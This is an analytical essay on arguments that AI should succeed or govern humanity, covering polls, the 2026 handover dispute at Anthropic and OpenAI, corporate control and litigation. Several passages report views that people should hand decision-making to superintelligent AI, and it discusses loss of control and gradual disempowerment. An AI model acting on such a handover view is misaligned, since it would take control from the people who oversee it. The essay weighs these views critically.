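Torres also calls the people in this second group "pro-extinctionists", but the evidence for this is thin. One example is Sam Altman, because he has advocated merging with machines. In May 2026, however, Altman said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them", The Nation reported. Another example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that digital copies of human minds might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits, but added that this carried risks. Torres acknowledges that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out.

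The charge therefore rests on Torres's own prediction of what posthumans would do. The prediction may be right, since humans have driven many species to extinction without meaning to. Torres could fairly accuse people who do not share it of carelessness, but they can want longer lives and better memories without wanting anyone to disappear, just as people can favour cars without favouring road deaths.

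Critics have other reasons to doubt that TESCREAL is a useful category. Its members disagree about the most important practical question, whether to build superhuman AI. Yudkowsky, a leading figure among the rationalists, wants governments to stop it, and Sun found that accelerationists use "doomer" as an insult for people like him. Many effective altruists give money to prevent malaria and have no opinion about uploading. Some of the ideas came from eugenics, but people who hold them now would not necessarily approve of forced sterilisation.

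Torres has also described TESCREAL as simply a name for the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. If that is the definition, TESCREAL is automatically dominant. To test whether a worldview is dominant, an investigator would have to list its beliefs first and then count how many people held them.

In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books, the astronomer Ćirković (2026) objects to what he calls a "false symmetry" between transhumanism and antihumanism, the view that the world would be better without humanity. One of the books, Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity*, treats both movements as rejections of the human race. An antihumanist may want forests to grow back over the cities where a transhumanist may want to live for a thousand years. They would want very different things from a government, even if they both imagine a world without present-day humans.

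### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit tried to explain the appeal of successionism, setting aside whether it is true. He started from the discomfort of thinking about AI. Many people believe that it is advancing quickly and may end in catastrophe, and those who work on it have to reconcile this with seeing themselves as decent. Stories that relieve the tension are likely to be repeated, whether or not they are true. One such story is that AI is humanity's rightful heir, which would make its builders heroes and the future good. Kulveit adds that AI chatbots can spread milder versions when they talk to users about partnership between humans and machines.

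This may explain why the idea is spreading now, but not how it began. Moravec was calling robots humanity's offspring in 1988, when few people worried about the dangers of AI. The same kind of explanation could also be given for beliefs that Kulveit shares. A critic could say that people worry about AI because they enjoy knowing a terrible secret, but that would not make the danger any less real.

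Sun's interviews offer a rough check on Kulveit's theory. The researchers she interviewed did feel the tension he describes, but few resolved it by welcoming succession. More often, they told themselves that the benefits would be worth the risk or that someone else would build the technology anyway. His theory correctly suggests that people in their position will find some comforting belief, but it does not specify which one. A better test would compare people who build AI despite thinking it dangerous with people who think it equally dangerous and do not build it. If Kulveit is right, successionism should be more common among the builders.

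### How many people hold the view

There is no reliable figure for how many people welcome succession, partly because it is unclear whom to count. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man at a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule over everyone permanently. He said he did not prefer this outcome but thought it better than everybody dying, so he expected succession without welcoming it. One of Sun's acquaintances was indifferent to what happened to humans, and Samuel's researcher cheerfully accepted human extinction. The first man would call succession likely, all three might call it acceptable, and perhaps only the last would call it desirable, so a survey's count would depend on which of these views it measured.

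Public statements are no easier to classify. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and Altman once told Verdon that he could not "outaccelerate" him. Samuel treats both as signs of successionism's growing influence, but Tan may only have meant that he favoured rapid progress, and Altman may have been joking. Counting every admirer of e/acc as a successionist would almost certainly make the total too high, but counting only those who say openly that humans should give way would make it too low, because the view is still taboo.

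A full room at an event doesn't show how many people welcome succession. Suppose an organiser has space for 100 guests and can reach every sympathiser among 10,000 AI researchers. The room will fill whether 2 per cent of the researchers are sympathetic or 20 per cent. Teslo found such thinking common after three weeks in San Francisco, while Sun, who has lived among these people for much longer, found it rare. Each met people through her own friends and invitations.

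## Opinion surveys and the record of who decides

Polling firms can measure how common a view is better than interviewers can, because they question thousands of people and weight the answers to match the population. They also reach the people Rubin suspected the forecasters of leaving out when they wrote "we".

Public opposition cannot stop anything unless someone has the power to act on it. The evidence about who has that power comes from company filings, government agreements and court cases.

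### Whether people want superhuman AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 US adults that asked directly about superhuman AI. The institute reported that 64 per cent thought companies should never build such AI, or should not build it until someone had proved it safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development.

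The 64 per cent combines people who answered "never" to superhuman AI with people who want proof of safety first and might accept it once they have that proof. Asking for proof is also an easy answer to choose, since hardly anybody would request a machine that might be unsafe. The institute had an interest in a large figure, because that month it organised an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

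Anthropic, which builds AI, has the opposite interest. Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for a survey series called the Anthropic Public Record. YouGov asked whom people trusted to decide how companies develop and use AI, but did not ask whether anyone should build superhuman AI. AI companies were trusted by 15 per cent, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. State and local government scored 19 per cent, the federal government and international bodies 20 per cent each, and independent experts 43 per cent. The survey also found that 71 per cent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans.

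The survey had so many respondents that its national figures have a margin of error of only 0.6 percentage points. The result is also hard to dismiss as self-serving, because Anthropic paid for the survey and hardly anyone in it trusted companies like Anthropic. The low trust supports the charge of unaccountability better than the charge of elitism, because people can object to a company making the decision and still expect to benefit from it. Of the same respondents, 48 per cent put curing diseases among their three main hopes for AI.

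Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed AI experts and the public in 2024 and found the experts far more positive about what AI could do, including for jobs. This fits Rubin's suspicion that the forecasters described a world that people like themselves would enjoy. But both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that the government would supervise it too loosely.

### How the wording changes the answer

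In the Anthropic survey, 27 per cent of respondents chose slowing down AI development as one of the three measures most likely to keep AI in humanity's interest. This is much lower than the Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent, but it does not necessarily show weaker opposition, because respondents could pick only three measures. Anyone who wanted to slow development, make companies legally liable for harm (47 per cent), put safety ahead of growth (44 per cent) and set up independent watchdogs (29 per cent) had to leave one out.

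The questions about hopes and fears differed in the same way. Respondents chose three hopes from a list of 17, but they could mark any number of 20 possible harms, and Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". As Anthropic points out, the 64 per cent who feared job losses therefore cannot be compared with the 48 per cent who hoped for cures.

Fear of a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. This was the question closest to a violent succession, but it measured worry, not approval. A person who thinks a disaster very unlikely may not worry about it.

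AI researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent. Fortune (2026) notes that the figure rose to 10 per cent when the question specified that humanity would lose control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The researchers probably had no settled estimate and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind.

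People also answer differently about themselves than about everyone else. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Likewise, people who tell a pollster that machines will probably replace humanity may not be thinking of their own children.

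None of these pollsters asked whether machines should succeed humanity. To ask this usefully, they would have to specify whether people would survive and keep an income and a vote. The word "replace" could mean either Moravec's comfortable retirement or extinction, and many people would accept only the retirement.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared Anthropic's employees with the American public. In August, the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. One result in the table, on independent research by 2027, comes from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

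| Answer | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will carry out a research study by itself by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own work that people expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |

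The two groups hardly differed about the present. About a quarter of each thought that existing AI could already design, conduct and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. *TecnoAndroid* concludes that access to better models cannot explain the gap, because such access should also have affected views of the present. This does not quite follow, because employees who have watched several models develop have learned mainly how quickly models improve, and the two groups disagree about the rate of improvement.

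The employees also work for a company whose value depends on high expectations of AI, as *TecnoAndroid* points out. They may be both well informed and biased. The public has been moving towards their view. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults in September, 44 per cent expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

These answers record what respondents expect, and people can expect something without consenting to it. Fortune reported that more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI laboratories signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and two current employees publicly agreed with him. Such people are alarmed because they expect very powerful AI soon.

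The Public Record survey shows the same difference among the public. Three quarters of respondents thought AI was at least as good as people at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even on the tasks they thought it did best. Across the survey's 14 tasks, though, people accepted AI more readily where they considered it more capable. Consent may therefore grow as the machines improve. That would help the builders' case if people consent freely and not because their employer leaves them no alternative.

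### The handover dispute

Neither survey covered whether Anthropic's employees wanted AI to take over decisions from people. People quarreled publicly over that question in November 2026.

It had begun a few weeks earlier, on 22 October, when Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, spoke at Harvard. In the published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he said he was speaking for himself. Like Moravec, Ball thought competition could push managers to leave their companies to machines, until people lost their leading place in the world. His new claim was that many people in the AI industry now expected this but seldom said so openly.

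Ball opposed it, and according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, his remedies included restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The magazine objected that this would give a handful of companies a monopoly. The measures that would keep machines under human control might thus give that control to very few people. In TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warns both that humanity might cede its future to AI and that one person, company or country might become far too powerful.

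In early November, Altman wrote on X that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should limit progress in AI, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He also rejected the idea that people might be reduced to doing tasks that AI systems considered worth rewarding, probably alluding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources based on what they judged worth rewarding in humans, though he added that those judgements could derive from human values.

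On 11 November Ruxandra Teslo published the essay that quoted a laboratory employee who expected a benevolent AI to rule permanently. Teslo used the term "handoverism" for this outlook, in which humanity survives but lets AI direct its future. She distinguished it from successionism, which she thought few people supported. As an example of handoverism, she cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that he would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction for humanity, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned with human values.

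On that condition the proposal is more reasonable than it sounds, because an AI that truly shared people's values would want for them what they want for themselves. Teslo doubted that anyone could establish that an AI shared those values. She also asked what part the consent of most of humanity would play. Alexander's condition does not settle that question, since a few engineers could be satisfied with an AI that most people had never had a chance to examine.

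After an Anthropic breakthrough on a famous mathematical problem, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

### What Axios reported and what Anthropic denied

Altman and Wang had not named Anthropic, but the news site Axios did on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources for a "common view" inside the company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity would hand over authority safely, and in many cases should.

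According to Mills, the reasoning behind this view is that if AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide will lead to deaths. Supporters give the example of self-driving cars, which they think should largely replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer. The argument is strong for single tasks but weaker for government, because no statistic can show which laws a country ought to have.

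Her sources may be accurate, but readers cannot tell how many there were, or whether a consensus "among some employees" meant a dozen people or several hundred. The claims also vary in strength. Every driver who follows a navigation app surrenders "some decision-making power", while the headline was about surrendering free will. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of a longer version of a follow-up story, cites people familiar with company discussions who say it is common to believe that AI *will* take over human decision-making functions. Someone who dreads that outcome could make the same prediction.

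The only document in the story is an old internal slide, made public through litigation, that contains the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills called it a product vision slide. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, traced it to a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's safety policy and doubted that it had full corporate approval. The journalist Garrison Lovely, writing in Obsolete, attributed it to Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. In Lovely's quotation, the phrase is in brackets, within a question about what the company's vision for a better world should be. The slide shows that someone senior was thinking about rule by AI, but the bracketed phrase could be a plan, a worry or a joke.

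An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trained its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied himself later that day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". Supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubted this, but held that people should not give up self-determination even if it were true, and wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

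He then separated governance from the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He described his view of this automation as mixed. He thought it would save many lives, but he could imagine slowing or stopping it where it threatened too many jobs. He also wanted the option of limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He thought no single party should decide all such cases, and he expected society, governments, companies and individual customers each to decide some of them.

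Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with everything he knew of Amodei's public statements. Amodei did address one of his earlier remarks, although a caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) says he did not address them. Mills had quoted him as saying that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons. Amodei answered that Anthropic had refused to let anyone use its existing models for such weapons, even when it faced legal sanctions.

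Amodei denied holding the view himself, whereas Mills's sources were describing other people at the company, so both accounts can be true. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also disavowed what Ball had called the silent consensus, but neither his statement nor the accounts of several unnamed employees show how common the view is there. Anthropic could easily find out by anonymously asking its employees, more than 1,300 of whom answered the August poll.

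### Whether tasks and government can be kept apart

Amodei's distinction matters because most people would accept an AI that designs drugs but reject being ruled by one. Castro (2026) observed in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the AI industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the two. Suppose a welfare office first uses AI to draft its letters, then to recommend who should receive a benefit, and finally gives one official 500 recommendations a day to approve. The official cannot read them properly, so in practice the AI decides who receives the benefit, even though each step only automated a task and nobody chose to hand over a part of government.

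Dean Ball wrote in *These Parchment Barriers* that people may lose their political power once states no longer need their labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same argument, but Ball made it as an employee of a leading AI company. Amodei accepts that automation has dangers, so the argument does not refute him, but it suggests that his opposition to government by AI will have little effect unless someone also limits the automation of officials' work.

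Amodei turned the criticism on his rivals, accusing some of them of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeated slogans about human control while selling products that automated as much as Anthropic's did. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Altman's and Wang's statements are evidence of what they want people to think they believe, but they don't show whether their companies would give up a profitable product to keep people in charge.

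OpenAI answered part of this on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement of principles titled *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said they would rather never build it than surrender human control by building it. They mentioned that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They wrote that how far machines should surpass people was a question "that society must answer", but they proposed standards for AI developers to share and did not describe how society would answer it.

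### The objection that nobody voted

Lovely thought the dispute missed the main issue. "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance," he wrote, arguing that a legitimate democratic process would begin with deciding whether to build such a machine. He compared Amodei to an entrepreneur who developed the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to the idea that a government might have a say in their use. His objection applies Winner's distinction between deciding whether to have a technology and deciding how to arrange it to a company that claims to be on the side of democracy.

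Lovely supported this claim with Anthropic's own attempts at consultation. The company and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, had asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude. Lovely called this little better than market research, since the company decided what to do with the answers and never asked whether Claude should exist. He also cited a CBS interview from September in which Amodei favoured some joint oversight by elected governments but said it would be "the work of years". Amodei has also written that powerful AI might arrive as early as 2027, in which case it would be built before the public had any say in it.

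Anthropic's defenders reasonably reply that if the company stopped alone, its competitors would continue, so a vote on what Anthropic should do would not decide whether anyone built the machine. Amodei also argued in June 2026 that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments, a proposal that went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This answers the complaint that he wants no supervision, but a power to block deployments would still let companies build the machines first.

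Lovely predicts that no public would vote for such AI, but the polls only partly support this. Few Americans want superhuman AI built quickly and without rules. But a referendum that promised cures for cancer and strict safety tests might go differently from one that mentioned only the loss of everyone's job, so whoever wrote the question would have considerable influence over the result.

Lovely was also willing to let machines make some decisions. He thought that if robot surgeons became much safer than human ones, it might be wrong to let a human operate. He objected to a small group making that choice for everyone, permanently. Unlike a patient, who can choose a human surgeon next time, a society that has handed its government over to machines may have no way to take it back.

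### Who could stop Anthropic from inside

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading the week before the Axios story. Fortune described the voting arrangements in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, and the seven co-founders jointly hold that share through a separate company.

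The trustees therefore have the most direct means of stopping Anthropic from the inside. They can replace directors, and a board can normally dismiss the chief executive or cancel a project. The founders can win almost any other vote. The remaining shareholders together have 49.9 per cent, so they would lose even if they all voted together. Their only real means of protest is to sell.

There is a good case for this arrangement, because shareholders often press a company to grow faster, and under these rules they could not punish the board for delaying a dangerous model. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, so they stand to make less money from taking risks. However, they can give the equity away and keep the controlling vote, which lapses only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The rules would also protect a decision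 to press ahead just as firmly.

Ordinary shareholder voting would not have provided political accountability either, because it allots votes by stock owned. A translator in Manila who loses her job to Claude cannot vote for the trustees or the founders, and owning one share would give her almost no influence.

Anthropic has already changed a safety rule when competition made it harder to keep. Until February 2026, its policy was to pause development of potentially dangerous models. It then decided not to pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). The change may be sensible, because a pause achieves less when another company already sells a similar model. But it also means that nobody outside Anthropic could hold it to the original promise.

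### What the government and the courts could stop

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Donald Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, discusses the administration's unusual use of "Super Intelligence" for all AI. In December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

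An auditor can discover that a company is breaking its commitments, and publicity may then embarrass the company into keeping them. But a voluntary accord does not give the auditor or the White House the power to halt a model. In the earlier game between two rival powers, such an accord would improve the chance of catching a breach but add almost nothing to the penalty. It may still help prepare for a later law, which would need auditors who already knew how to inspect such companies.

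The accord is also an agreement between executives and a president. Voters have indirect influence over the government's side because they can remove the president at an election, but Congress had not passed a federal law on AI as of September, according to HRD America's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'*. The article also reported that officials were leaning towards a scheme in which companies would assess certain models themselves before launch.

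Rather than wait for Congress, the nonprofit Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They asked for an order blocking further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

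If the nonprofits win, a judge could order the companies to stop and punish them for disobeying, which nobody can do under the accord. But the nonprofits face serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they have lost money or property, and nobody has yet lost either to a future catastrophe. An executive who warns that a technology might be dangerous has not admitted that developing it is an unfair business practice. An order would also bind only the companies in the case, so developers in China could continue.

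The lawsuit gives outsiders a way to question the builders, and if it survives the early stages, the companies may have to hand over internal documents. Litigation has already revealed Anthropic's slide about a god in a box.

Only a legislature could impose a ban that covered every company in the country. Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and prohibit superintelligence, Fortune (2026) reported. Congress could pass such a bill by its ordinary procedure, so Americans have a lawful way to refuse the technology. This qualifies Lovely's complaint, because although nobody voted to build superhuman AI, elected representatives could have forbidden it and had not done so.

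The charge of unaccountability is therefore stronger against the companies than against the political system. Outsiders can question and sue Anthropic, but they cannot remove the people who run it. Elected officials could take control of the decision but have mostly left it to the companies. Surveys and filings support the charge of elitism less well. They show that a small group with unusual expectations has the power to decide, but not that it will keep the benefits.

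Opinion surveys and records of voting control also cannot show what the builders intend. Seven founders would arrange to keep 50.1 per cent of the vote whether they wanted to protect a cautious company from greedy investors or simply to stay in charge. An employee who hopes that machines will replace humanity and a colleague who is terrified of that outcome could both tick the box for a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.
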